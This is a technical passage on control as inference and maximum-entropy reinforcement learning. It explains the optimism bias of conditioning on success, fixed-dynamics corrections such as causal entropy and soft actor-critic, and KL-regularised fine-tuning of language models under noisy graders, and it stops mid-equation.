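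The algorithm raises the certainty equivalent in every round, as intended, but the average payoff falls each time. It converges to the success-maximising policy. Bhole and colleagues credit 2024 work by Tom Lefebvre for the general result that the repeated M-projection converges to risk-seeking control. They also cite Toussaint, and Erfaun Noorani and John Baras, for the expectation-maximisation view.

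Repeating the I-projection has the opposite effect on this bet. Each round multiplies the odds of gambling by exp(0.4 − 1), or 0.55, and after five rounds the probability of gambling is below 5%. The limit is ordinary risk-neutral control, a result that Bhole and colleagues credit to Konrad Rawlik and colleagues (2012). This happens because the penalised objective equals the expected return at the current policy and is never higher than the expected return at any other policy, so a new policy that improves the penalised objective improves the expected return by at least as much. The same reasoning applies to the M-projection, with the certainty equivalent in place of the expected return.

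For a single choice, the formulation with separate policy and transition temperatures describes repeated M-projection exactly. After n rounds, the policy temperature is α/n and the transition temperature is still α. The policy therefore becomes more deterministic but no more optimistic, whereas lowering α in plain inference reduces both temperatures. Suppose that the safe action has a reward of 2. At α = 1 the gamble is worth 1.85, so repeated M-projection converges to a policy that always plays safe. Lowering α to 0.5 raises the gamble's value to 2.85, and the posterior policy then gambles with probability 0.85.

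Gradient ascent can also maximise the likelihood. The gradient of log P(success | π) equals the average, over successful trajectories, of the gradient of Σ log π(a|s). Abdulsamad and colleagues estimate this gradient by sampling successful trajectories with a particle method, and use it to train neural-network policies. Their method removes a bias that earlier sampling methods introduced into the gradient, but it does not remove the risk preference, which comes from the objective.

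### A family that runs from caution to optimism

Bhole and colleagues describe the posterior policy as optimal for a planner that imagines its own transitions. Ito and Kashima describe it without imagined transitions, by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence as a special case. They fit real policies, under the true dynamics, by minimising the divergence of order 1 + η,

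D(policy||p*) = (1/η) log E_π[(policy/p*)^η],

for any η above −1 other than 0. As η approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence of the I-projection.

The dynamics cancel in the ratio as before. With a uniform reference policy and α = 1, minimising the divergence amounts to minimising

(1/η) log E_π[exp(−η(R − Σ log π(a|s)))].

This is an exponential-utility problem in which the agent receives, besides the reward, a bonus of −log π(a|s) for taking an improbable action. The average of that bonus is the policy's entropy. Positive η makes the agent risk-averse and negative η makes it risk-seeking. Ito and Kashima prove that the optimal policy is always proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), with

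Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/η) log E[exp(−ηV(s'))].

The recursion is the two-price recursion at α = 1 with a transition price of −1/η. In the bet, the probability of gambling is 0.29 at η = 1, 0.35 at η = 0 (the maximum-entropy case), and 0.50 at η = −0.5. It rises to 0.70, the posterior policy's value, as η approaches −1. Any transition price between 0 and α, a range that the two-price formulation covers but the Rényi family does not, would give a still more optimistic policy.

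The posterior policy appears only as a limit because, at η = −1 exactly, every policy that gives some probability to each action scores the same. The exponential of the bonus contributes a factor of 1/π(a|s) at every step, which cancels the probability with which the policy takes the action. Just above −1 there is a unique best policy, and it approaches the posterior policy as η falls. Dividing the divergence by its order, 1 + η, keeps it from vanishing in this limit and turns it into the KL divergence of the M-projection, so the Rényi family connects the two projections.

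Under deterministic dynamics, every η gives the same optimal policy. Ito and Kashima point out that this is less obvious than it looks, because a soft policy makes the outcome random even when the environment is deterministic. Under the optimal policy, log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s), so the reward plus the bonus at each step equals V(s) − V(s'). Summed along a trajectory, these differences cancel to leave the value of the starting state. The total of reward and bonus is therefore the same on every run, so the agent's attitude to risk makes no difference.

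For linear dynamics with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the average action of the soft policy equals the action that ordinary risk-sensitive control would choose.

Ito and Kashima turned the family into a learning algorithm by modifying soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy method that trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance. They trained policies on a pendulum of length 1.0, with η set to −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, and used standard soft actor-critic for η = 0. They then applied one policy for each η, without retraining, to pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5.

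The policies performed almost equally well during training. On the longer pendulums, policies with larger η lost less performance, and only the policy with η = 0.02 kept nearly the same distribution of costs. The standard policy developed a second cluster of high-cost runs at length 1.5. Learning failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the algorithm uses exponentials of η times the estimated costs, which became numerically unstable.

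The experiment is weak evidence about attitudes to risk. The simulated pendulum moves deterministically once it has started, so by Ito and Kashima's own theorem η should not alter the exact optimal policy. The differences must come from approximate learning or from the selection of a single policy for each setting. The values of η are also tiny compared with the value that corresponds to plain inference, which is −1/α, or −10 at the experiment's temperature of 0.1.

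### When the agent really chooses the transitions

In one class of problems, the imagined transitions are real. Bert Kappen developed it for continuous time and Emanuel Todorov for discrete steps, independently of each other. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, review both versions. The environment has passive dynamics p(s'|s), which describe what happens if the agent does nothing. The agent can replace them with any distribution q(s'|s) that uses only the possible next states, at a cost of α per unit of KL divergence. If r(s) is the reward for being in state s, the optimal value satisfies

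V(s) = r(s) + max over q of { E_q[V(s')] − α KL(q||p) }.

The KL identity replaces the maximum with α log E_p[exp(V(s')/α)]. Writing z(s) = exp(V(s)/α) then gives

z(s) = exp(r(s)/α) E_p[z(s')],

which is linear in z. The optimal q is proportional to p(s'|s) z(s').

Linear equations are much easier to solve than equations that contain a maximum. In a test problem where a car has to drive out of a valley and park on a hill, Dvijotham and Todorov report that iterating this equation was 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, the two standard methods. All three found control laws that performed identically. If two tasks differ only in their final rewards, adding their z functions gives the solution to a third task, whose exponentiated final reward is the sum of the first two tasks' exponentiated final rewards. A program can also estimate z without solving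 any equation, by simulating the passive dynamics and averaging exp(R/α) over the runs. In continuous time, this average is called a path integral.

The logarithmic average in this problem represents effort, and the agent is risk-neutral. If the agent in the bet could load the dice, with an effort penalty of α = 1 per unit of KL divergence, it would really win 86% of its gambles. Its true average payoff after subtracting the penalty would be 1.85, the certainty equivalent.

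Physical systems meet the condition when control and noise act through the same channel. For example, suppose a cart earns k for each unit of distance it travels. A controller moves it by u at an effort cost of cu²/2, and Gaussian noise with variance σ² adds to the movement. The best push is u = k/c, which earns k²/(2c) on average after subtracting the effort cost. If the cart is not pushed, the certainty equivalent of its random reward at temperature α is k²σ²/(2α), which equals k²/(2c) when α = cσ². At that temperature, the risk-seeking value of the passive cart equals the risk-neutral value of the optimally controlled one. Theodorou, Dvijotham and Todorov prove the corresponding result for a broad class of continuous-time systems in *From information theoretic dualities to Path Integral and Kullback Leibler control*.

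The example also shows how the equivalence can fail. The effort cost and the noise together determine the temperature, so a designer cannot choose it freely. If a program used half the correct temperature, it would calculate the cart's value as k²/c, twice the true optimum, and would push the cart twice as hard as it should. The reward for distance would then only offset the effort cost, leaving an average net reward of zero. The equivalence also fails if noise acts where the control cannot, as when a crosswind pushes a vehicle that can only accelerate or brake. Dvijotham and Todorov strictly require that anything the controller can achieve must also be able to happen by chance, and vice versa.

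An agent of this kind can have a separate attitude to the risk from the noise that remains. Dvijotham and Todorov add a second player who also shifts the transitions, to help or oppose the controller. In their example, a vehicle tries to stay as high as possible on terrain with a tall, steep hill and a lower, gentler one. A small disturbance can push it off the steep peak. With a helper, which corresponds to risk-seeking, the controller favours the steep hill, and with an opponent it favours the gentle one. Without a second player, it divides its time about evenly between them.

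Plain inference has the same computational advantages even when the agent does not choose the transitions. In the two-price recursion, exponentiating Q(s,a)/α gives

exp(r(s,a)/α) × (E[exp(V(s')/ω)])^(ω/α).

When ω = α, the power disappears and the equation for z(s) = exp(V(s)/α) becomes linear. Bhole and colleagues show that the solution by simulation and the rule for combining tasks follow from this. For deterministic dynamics, the equation is linear for any ω. In a random environment, a program that relies on the linear equation must set ω equal to its temperature α, with the optimism this implies, whether or not the agent can influence chance.

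### What discounting changes

All of these equivalences assume that the return is a plain sum of rewards. With a discount factor of δ per step, the equation for an agent that chooses its transitions becomes

z(s) = exp(r(s)/α) E_p[z(s')^δ],

and the power δ destroys the linearity. Dvijotham and Todorov leave discounted problems out of their framework for this reason. Theodorou and colleagues do list them among the problems that KL control covers, and the KL cost does still give an explicit best q, but the equation to be solved is no longer linear.

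A program can preserve the link to the likelihood of success by discounting the rewards inside the optimality variables, so that "yes" at step t has a probability proportional to exp(δ^t r/α). The likelihood then measures the exponential utility of the discounted return, a criterion that leads to time-dependent policies. Suppose the agent faces the original choice between a sure 1 and the gamble at every step, with α = 1 and δ = 0.9. The effective temperature at step t is α/δ^t, and the gamble is attractive only while this is below about 1.97. The agent gambles on the first seven offers and takes the sure 1 on all later ones. If it started afresh at the eighth offer, it would gamble again, so its plan is not consistent over time. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies how such policies eventually become stationary and describes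 their dependence on time as intrinsic.

The recursive alternative, which applies the certainty equivalent at each step, avoids this. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this recursion guarantees an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time. However, its value can differ from the exponential utility of the discounted return. For example, if the gamble's outcome arrives two steps from now and nothing before then is uncertain, the discounted return at α = 1 and δ = 0.9 has a mean of 0.32 and a certainty equivalent of 1.24. A recursion that discounts the next value before exponentiating it, as Thoppe and colleagues do for a risk-averse agent, gives 1.37. By Jensen's inequality, the two quantities agree only if the return from the next state onwards is certain, although a theorem in their paper equates them.

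A third approach leaves rewards undiscounted and lets each run end with probability 1 − δ after every step. For a risk-neutral agent this is equivalent to discounting, and it keeps the inference equation linear. Under plain inference, however, the agent is also optimistic about whether the run will continue. A sure reward of 5 one step ahead has a discounted value of 4.5 at δ = 0.9. With random endings and α = 1, its value under plain inference is log(0.9 × e⁵ + 0.1), or 4.90, and the inferred probability of surviving to collect it is more than 99.9%.

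## Corrections that hold the dynamics fixed

Plain inference is optimistic about chance because it revises the transition probabilities as well as the policy. The correction holds those probabilities fixed and changes only the policy. Researchers have derived it from a theory of how to predict behaviour and from a restricted form of approximate inference. Both give the fixed-dynamics backup, Q = r + E[V(s')], which takes an ordinary expectation over next states. A later method gets the same policy from exact inference by first replacing the dynamics with a more pessimistic version.

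### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, wanted to predict the actions of an agent that learns the state of the world one step at a time. Ordinary conditional probability suits this task badly, because it conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including those that come later:

P(actions | states) = Π P(a_t | s_1, …, s_T, a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

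Causally conditioned probability, written with a double bar, stops at the present:

P(actions || states) = Π P(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

A policy gives the probability of the actions conditioned only on the past, since no agent can react to a state that has not happened yet. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy and the dynamics, where the dynamics give the probability of the states given the earlier actions.

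Causal entropy is the average of −log P(actions || states). When the policy depends only on the current state, it equals E[−Σ log π(a|s)], the summed uncertainty of each action given the state in which the agent chose it. It is never smaller than the ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given all the states, because conditioning on future states as well can only reduce uncertainty on average. If an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to gamble in the bet, the next state always reveals which action it took, so the conditional entropy is zero. The causal entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the uncertainty created by the coin toss.

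The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most uncertain distribution that agrees with the evidence. Here the evidence is the average values of features, which are measurable quantities f(s,a) such as distance travelled or time spent in a lane. Ziebart and colleagues therefore look for the policy that maximises causal entropy, subject to the expected feature totals equalling the observed ones. The transition probabilities are given, so the optimisation cannot alter them.

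### From the optimisation problem to the backup

The standard way to handle the condition on the features is to attach a weight to each one, called a Lagrange multiplier. Collect the weights in a vector θ. For fixed weights, the problem becomes to maximise

E[Σ (θ·f(s,a) − log π(a|s))],

apart from a constant. The term θ·f(s,a) acts as a reward measured in units of the temperature, r/α, so this is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Choosing the weights to fit observed behaviour is a way of inferring someone's rewards.

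The solution works backwards. At the last step, the policy has to maximise the average of θ·f(s,a) − log π(a|s) over actions. By the KL identity, the maximum is V(s) = log Σ exp(θ·f(s,a)). One step earlier, an action brings θ·f(s,a) now and, if the agent acts optimally afterwards, V(s') from the next state on. The next state follows the given dynamics, so the expected contribution is the plain mean of V(s'). This gives

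Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + E[V(s')],

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over actions,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

and the same step repeats back to the start. This recursion is Theorem 1 of Ziebart and colleagues. Multiplying by α turns the first line into the fixed-dynamics backup. With a uniform reference policy, V(s) is lower by α log k at each choice among k actions, which changes nothing if every state offers the same number.

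The corrected recursion differs from the backward messages of plain inference in the order in which it takes the logarithm and the expectation over next states. Plain inference uses log E[exp(V(s'))], the logarithm of an average, while the corrected recursion uses E[V(s')], the average of a logarithm.

Ziebart and colleagues derive the theorem by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. This requires that some policy can match the features and that every action has positive probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out every step of the derivation. They warn that the problem is not convex in general when the variables are the action probabilities at each step. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole sequences as variables, which makes the problem convex.

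### A guarantee about prediction

Log-loss, the usual score for a probabilistic forecast, is −log q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses. Theorem 3 of Ziebart and colleagues states that the maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over all true policies that have the observed feature averages and act under the known dynamics.

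In a simple example without chance, someone chooses repeatedly among three actions that pay 0, 1 and 2, and earns 1 on average. The maximum-entropy forecast gives each action a probability of one third, so it has a log loss of log 3, or 1.10, per choice however the person behaves. A forecast that puts 0.98 on the middle action and 0.01 on each of the others has a loss of only 0.02 per choice if the person always takes the middle action, but 4.6 if the person switches between the other two.

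The recursion explains why the loss does not depend on the true policy. Its last line gives

log π(a|s) = θ·f(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s).

If we sum this along a trajectory and average over trajectories, each E[V(s')] cancels the V(s) of the next step, leaving an expected log-loss of V at the starting state minus θ times the average feature totals. Those totals are the same for every policy that fits the evidence, so the expected loss is too. No other forecast can have a lower worst-case loss, because the true policy might be the maximum-causal-entropy policy, and the best forecast of any policy is the policy itself.

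The cancellation requires the plain mean of V(s'). With the optimistic backup, the term in Q exceeds the average V(s') that follows by an amount that depends on how often the true policy takes risks. Ziebart and colleagues note that the guarantee fails for methods that maximise other entropies and then average out the future states.

Chen and Ziebart (2013), in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, prove the matching result for the reverse task, where the policy is known and the dynamics are not. Their proof treats estimation as a game between a forecaster and an opponent who picks the true process. Under mild conditions, the order of play makes no difference. If the forecaster moves second, the best reply is to copy the opponent's process. The loss is then the causal entropy of that process, so the opponent picks the process with the highest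 causal entropy. For games with several players, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, restate the guarantee in terms of money. Someone who uses the forecast to bet on the players' actions at uniform odds gets the best worst-case growth rate.

Ziebart and colleagues compared their causal model with an earlier model that averages over future states and so uses the optimistic backup. They simulated three agents that chase or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's attempted moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. For each of six settings, they fitted both models to five runs of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth run. The causal model's predictions were consistently better. They explain that the earlier model describes an agent that incurs a penalty to ignore the randomness of its own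 moves.

The simulated agents were risk-neutral, since they followed optimal policies for randomly drawn planning horizons. The test therefore confirms that the optimistic model misdescribes risk-neutral planners, but it does not show which model describes people better. The guarantee applies to forecasts rather than to the reward that a policy earns.

### Noisy places and lucky places

The entropy of a whole trajectory contains more than the causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer split it with the chain rule:

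entropy of trajectory = causal entropy + transition entropy,

where the transition entropy is the summed uncertainty of each next state given the state and action before it, and the starting state is fixed. For the agent that tosses a coin over the bet, the causal entropy is 0.69. The gamble's outcome has an entropy of 0.33 and the agent gambles half the time, which adds 0.16, for a total of 0.86.

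Suppose that a designer rewards the entropy of the whole trajectory, with the true dynamics in force. Every action then earns a bonus of α times the entropy of its outcome, and the backup becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α H(p(·|s,a)) + E[V(s')].

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) calls the extra term "bonus entropy" and explains that it attracts policies to the most random parts of the environment. Causal entropy leaves this term out.

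A reward for transition entropy draws the agent to actions with noisy outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are good. This differs from the optimism of plain inference, which conditions on success and so favors actions that could turn out well by luck. The two faults are easy to confuse because both overvalue actions with random outcomes, but at α = 1 they can assign the same action very different values.

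| Action | Mean value | Value with transition entropy rewarded | Value under plain inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to one of ten equally likely states, each worth 1 | 1 | 3.30 | 1 |
| The gamble in the bet | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.85 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 20, otherwise 0 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 6.19 |

The first action is pure noise, but all its outcomes are equally good, so assuming good luck doesn't raise its value and plain inference values it correctly. The last action almost always gives nothing, so it has hardly any entropy, but its rare prize dominates the average of exponentials. In the bet, an agent rewarded for transition entropy gambles with probability 0.43, compared with 0.35 for the corrected method and 0.70 for plain inference.

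An example from Gleave and Toyer separates the two faults. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long, safe route, or try a shortcut that leads with equal probability to the goal or to a trap worth −100. The shortcut's mean value is −49.5. Its transition entropy is log 2, so rewarding entropy raises the value only to −48.8, and the agent still avoids it. Plain inference instead subtracts log 2 from the value of the goal, as the penalty for assuming that the shortcut works, which gives 0.31. With a uniform choice between the routes as the reference policy and no discounting, the posterior policy takes the shortcut one time in three. If discounting lowers the value of the longer route enough, plain inference ranks the shortcut first.

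Replacing trajectory entropy with causal entropy removes the incentive to seek noisy transitions. The optimistic assumption that transitions will turn out well disappears only because the optimisation also holds the transition probabilities fixed.

### Freezing the transitions

Levine reaches the same backup from the inference side. He approximates the trajectory posterior by structured variational inference, in which the approximating distribution q keeps part of the model's original structure, such as a chain of states and actions. Levine gives q the true starting probabilities and the true transitions and leaves only the policy free:

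q(τ) = p(s_1) Π π(a|s) p(s'|s,a).

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so

log P(success) ≥ E_q[log p(τ, success) − log q(τ)].

The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound. The dynamics cancel as before, and after multiplication by α the bound equals, apart from a constant, the objective of the I-projection,

E_π[R] − α KL(π||π₀),

with the divergence summed along the trajectory. Levine points out that the maximum causal entropy method is equivalent to this formulation.

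To maximise the bound, he again works backwards. Once the later steps are optimal, the part of the objective that depends on the policy in state s equals

V(s) − α KL(π || π*).

V(s) and π* depend on Q as they do in plain inference, but now Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]. When π = π*, the divergence is zero, so only V(s) passes back to the previous step. The expectation is again a plain mean because q contains the true transitions.

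The same bound allows further restrictions on the policy. Levine mentions policies of a particular form, such as a neural network, and policies that depend on only part of the state. In each case the program searches for the best policy that the agent could carry out.

For the bet at α = 1, the corrected values are 0.4 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. The correction lowers the probability of gambling from 0.70 to 0.35 and raises the average payoff from 0.58 to 0.79. Lowering the temperature now improves the policy.

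| Temperature α | Gambling, plain inference | Gambling, fixed dynamics | Average payoff, fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

With the dynamics held fixed, losses also count in full. A 10% chance of losing L lowers an action's value by 0.1 L for any L, whereas plain inference at α = 1 lowers it by at most 0.105.

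### Why the bound stays loose

Variational methods usually aim for a lower bound close to the quantity it bounds, because a small gap means an accurate approximation. With frozen dynamics the gap can be large even at the optimum. In the bet at α = 1, with a uniform prior over the two actions, the log-evidence is

log(0.5 × 6.36 + 0.5 × 2.72) = 1.51.

The best lower bound is

log(0.5 × exp(0.4) + 0.5 × exp(1)) = 0.74.

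Subtracting 4 from every payoff, as the optimality variables require, lowers both figures by 4 and leaves the gap at 0.77.

The gap is the minimum divergence of the I-projection, and it has two parts. The first, 0.25, comes from the probability of gambling, which is 0.35 under the fitted distribution and 0.70 under the posterior. The second comes from the probability of winning, because the fitted distribution has to use the true value of 0.10, while the posterior has 0.86. This mismatch adds 1.45 each time the agent gambles, which it does 35% of the time, so it contributes 0.51 on average.

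A policy can remove the second part of the gap only by avoiding gambles, which would make its actions fit the posterior worse. A more flexible q with free transitions could close the gap completely, but it would then equal the trajectory posterior and share its optimism, so the more accurate approximation would give a worse plan.

If the program can represent every policy and knows the dynamics, the backward recursion finds the exact maximum of the corrected objective, even though the bound is loose. The result is an approximation only as a description of successful trajectories.

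### Exact inference with pessimistic dynamics

Some researchers find it unsatisfying to freeze part of the posterior in a method that otherwise relies on Bayes' rule. Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, keep the inference exact and change the problem it is applied to. They choose false dynamics that are just pessimistic enough for the optimistic bias of inference to restore the true ones.

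Conditioning on success multiplies each transition probability by exp(V(s')/α) and rescales. The false dynamics therefore divide by the same factor in advance:

p_b(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a) exp(−V(s')/α) / C, where C = E[exp(−V(s')/α)].

Conditioning the model with the false dynamics cancels the exponentials, so the posterior dynamics equal p. A risk-averse planner would imagine the same false dynamics at temperature −α.

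Correct transitions alone do not ensure a correct policy, since the values also have to come out right. Under the false dynamics, the logarithmic term in the optimistic backup is

α log E_b[exp(V(s')/α)] = −α log C,

which is the risk-averse certainty equivalent and lies below the mean. Arriojas and colleagues make up the difference with an addition to the reward, equal to α times the KL divergence from the true dynamics to the false ones:

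δ(s,a) = α KL(p||p_b) = E[V(s')] + α log C.

The two terms add up to E[V(s')], so the optimistic backup on the altered problem gives the same values as the fixed-dynamics backup on the original.

In the bet at α = 1, the true 0.1 chance of winning is replaced with a false chance of 0.002. Plain inference values the bet at these false odds at 0.103. Adding 0.297 to the reward brings the total to 0.4, the true mean. Conditioning on success raises the chance of winning from 0.002 back to exactly 0.1.

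In a longer problem, the false dynamics depend on the values V, which are known only after the problem is solved. The program by Arriojas and colleagues therefore solves the inference problem with the current dynamics and rewards, uses the resulting values to update both, and repeats. Each solution comes from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the transitions, the reference policy and the exponentiated rewards. The program stops when the KL divergence between the posterior and true dynamics is below one millionth for every state and action.

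The main example is a windy cliff, a small maze where every step costs 1, a trap costs 5, and wind may push the agent off course in six cells. In the case shown, the wind pushes left 35% of the time and down 35%. At a temperature of 0.02, the agent that plans by plain inference greatly underestimates how often it will fall. With the altered dynamics and rewards, its expectations become realistic. In a larger maze with randomly placed traps and winds, the result agreed with the solution from standard value and policy iteration.

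They also tested a version that learns without a model of the environment, using a single dataset collected on the windy cliff with a uniform policy. The first policy it learned was optimistic and performed poorly, but later rounds removed the optimism and recovered the optimal policy.

The false dynamics can also be chosen for a target other than the original environment. In another maze, Arriojas and colleagues took away the agent's ability to move up. Starting from the old dynamics, their method found a new policy that used the wind to carry the agent towards the goal.

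All of these tests used problems small enough to store in a table. Arriojas and colleagues have not proved that the alternation converges, although it did in their experiments. Each round also requires solving a complete planning problem, whereas the ordinary soft recursion finds the same policy directly. The method's contribution is therefore mainly theoretical, showing that Bayesian inference can produce the risk-neutral policy if the right amount of pessimism is first built into the model.

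### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic and soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm, both use the fixed-dynamics backup and are risk-neutral about chance. Many accounts introduce them through control as inference, so readers may assume that they share its optimism. Levine derives both from the bound with transitions held fixed, and Arriojas and colleagues say that soft actor-critic's backup avoids the optimism problem.

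This follows from how the algorithms learn. Neither needs the transition probabilities. The agent takes action a in state s, observes a reward r and a next state s', and computes the target r + V(s'). Training adjusts the estimate of Q(s,a) to reduce its squared distance from such targets. The mean of the targets minimizes the average squared distance, so the estimate moves towards r + E[V(s')]. For the gamble, the target is 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the estimate settles at 0.4.

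In soft Q-learning, V(s') is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values in the next state. The optimistic backup uses a similar formula, but here the sum is over the agent's actions, not over next states. The algorithm computes V(s') for each observed next state, then averages the results. Soft actor-critic trains a separate policy and estimates V(s') as the average of Q(s',a') − α log π(a'|s') over that policy's actions. The two estimates agree at the optimum.

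Risk-neutrality here applies to the sum of the rewards and the entropy bonuses. Even without overestimating its chance of a good outcome, a soft agent may accept a lower expected reward to reach a state where it can keep its choices varied, and at a high temperature it will often take bad gambles at random, as it does 35% of the time in the bet at α = 1.

Boltzmann exploration, an older technique, also chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). It learns Q with the ordinary maximum over actions, so its values don't account for the randomness of its later choices. Levine therefore classes it as an exploration heuristic that does not optimise the maximum-entropy objective. Its backup averages over next states, so it too is risk-neutral about random transitions.

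### What the correction costs

Plain inference leads to a linear equation for z(s) = exp(V(s)/α), and the correction destroys that linearity. Exponentiating the fixed-dynamics backup gives

exp(Q(s,a)/α) = exp(r(s,a)/α) × exp(E[log z(s')]).

The last factor is the geometric mean of z over next states, whereas plain inference uses the arithmetic mean. For the gamble at α = 1, the geometric mean is exp(0.4), or 1.49, and the arithmetic mean is 6.36. Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean is linear in z only when a single next state is possible.

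The shortcuts that depend on linearity disappear too. A program can no longer find z in a random environment by solving one system of linear equations. It can't combine the solutions of two tasks by adding their z functions, because the geometric mean of a sum is generally not the sum of the geometric means. Osa and colleagues mention that linearly solvable models also let a program estimate a demonstrator's value function without repeatedly solving the planning problem.

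Exact inference in the original model does not give the corrected values. General-purpose inference software can compute the backward messages because they are ordinary conditional probabilities. The corrected values are not the logarithms of any such probabilities, so a programmer has to write a planning recursion or maximise a variational bound. Levine concedes that fixing the dynamics by hand is "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from the standard framework, then shows that it amounts to variational inference.

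The extra computation is often modest. When the dynamics are known and the task has a fixed length, one backward pass is still enough. Each step averages over next states and takes a log-sum-exp over actions, much as before. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the problem still has a closed-form solution, which Ziebart and colleagues derive.

Discounting makes the linear equation nonlinear, but in the corrected recursion it only multiplies E[V(s')] by the discount factor. Gleave and Toyer note that for any discount factor below 1, applying the recursion repeatedly converges to a unique solution even when the task never ends.

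The correction hurts planning by simulation the most. Plain inference needs only the average of exp(R/α) over complete runs of the reference policy. The corrected value alternates at every step between an ordinary average over chance outcomes and an exponential average over actions, so a program can't pool complete runs into a single average. It has to simulate many outcomes of each action and many further actions from each outcome, or learn an estimate of V to replace the later branches.

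## KL-regularised objectives and whose randomness they reward

Developers usually fine-tune a language model with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The model writes an answer y to a prompt, a grader gives it a score r(y), and training maximises

E_π[r] − α KL(π||π₀),

where the reference policy π₀ is normally a frozen copy of the model. An answer is one choice from a huge set of possible texts, so the KL identity applies directly. The highest value that any policy can reach is

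α log E_π₀[exp(r/α)],

and only one policy reaches it: π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α)/Z, with Z = E_π₀[exp(r/α)].

This value is also the certainty equivalent that a risk-seeking agent would assign to an answer drawn from the reference policy. If the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, its average score is 0.10. At α = 0.1, however, the certainty equivalent is 0.77.

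The apparent risk-seeking is harmless here because the randomness is in the model's own answers, and training changes their probabilities. The trained policy answers correctly 99.96% of the time. Its average score is almost 1, and subtracting a KL penalty of 0.23 leaves 0.77.

This still holds when a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Adding a given token to a given text has only one possible result, so the dynamics are deterministic and the optimistic backup equals the fixed-dynamics backup. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, the penalties at each step add up to a KL divergence between complete trajectories. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) can therefore describe fine-tuning as conditioning on success without adding optimism about random outcomes.

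### A grader that gives the same answer different scores

Luck enters if the grader is random. Suppose that answer A always scores 0.6, while answer B scores 1 or 0 with equal chance, as when a language model acting as judge changes its verdict from run to run. At α = 0.1, the result depends on where the averaging happens:

- inside the exponent, exp(E[r]/α), B is worth 0.5 and A wins;
- outside it, E[exp(r/α)], B is worth 0.93 and B wins.

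In the objective, E_π[r] is an ordinary average over everything random, including the grader, so the optimal policy favours A. B gains only if an algorithm puts single noisy scores into the formula for π*. When the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, common training methods produce the following results.

| Method | Treatment of noisy scores | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | averages them | 0.27 |
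| Least-squares regression on fresh samples | averages them | 0.27 |
| Policy gradient, scores normalised within pairs | counts which answer wins more often | 0.50 |
| Imitation of answers weighted by exp(score/α) | exponentiates each one | 0.96 |

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its score, so noise in the scores averages out over many samples. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that independent, zero-mean noise in the rewards does not change the expected update of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The same is true of noise that affects only some answers, as long as the update is linear in the score. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes PPO and GRPO as the main algorithms in current use. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and GRPO adds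 it to the objective, but neither puts the score inside an exponential.

GRPO does include one non-linear step. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) uses this rule to train an agent that calls tools, with a language model judging the final answer. In a group of one A and one B, the higher score always becomes +1 and the lower −1, so the two answers tie on average and A's higher mean has no effect. If B scored 1 with probability 0.55, such pairs would favour B on average, although its mean would still be below A's 0.6. Large groups avoid most of this distortion because each score then has little influence on the standard deviation.

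Regression methods fit the formula for π* directly. Taking its logarithm gives

α log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y) − V, with V = α log Z,

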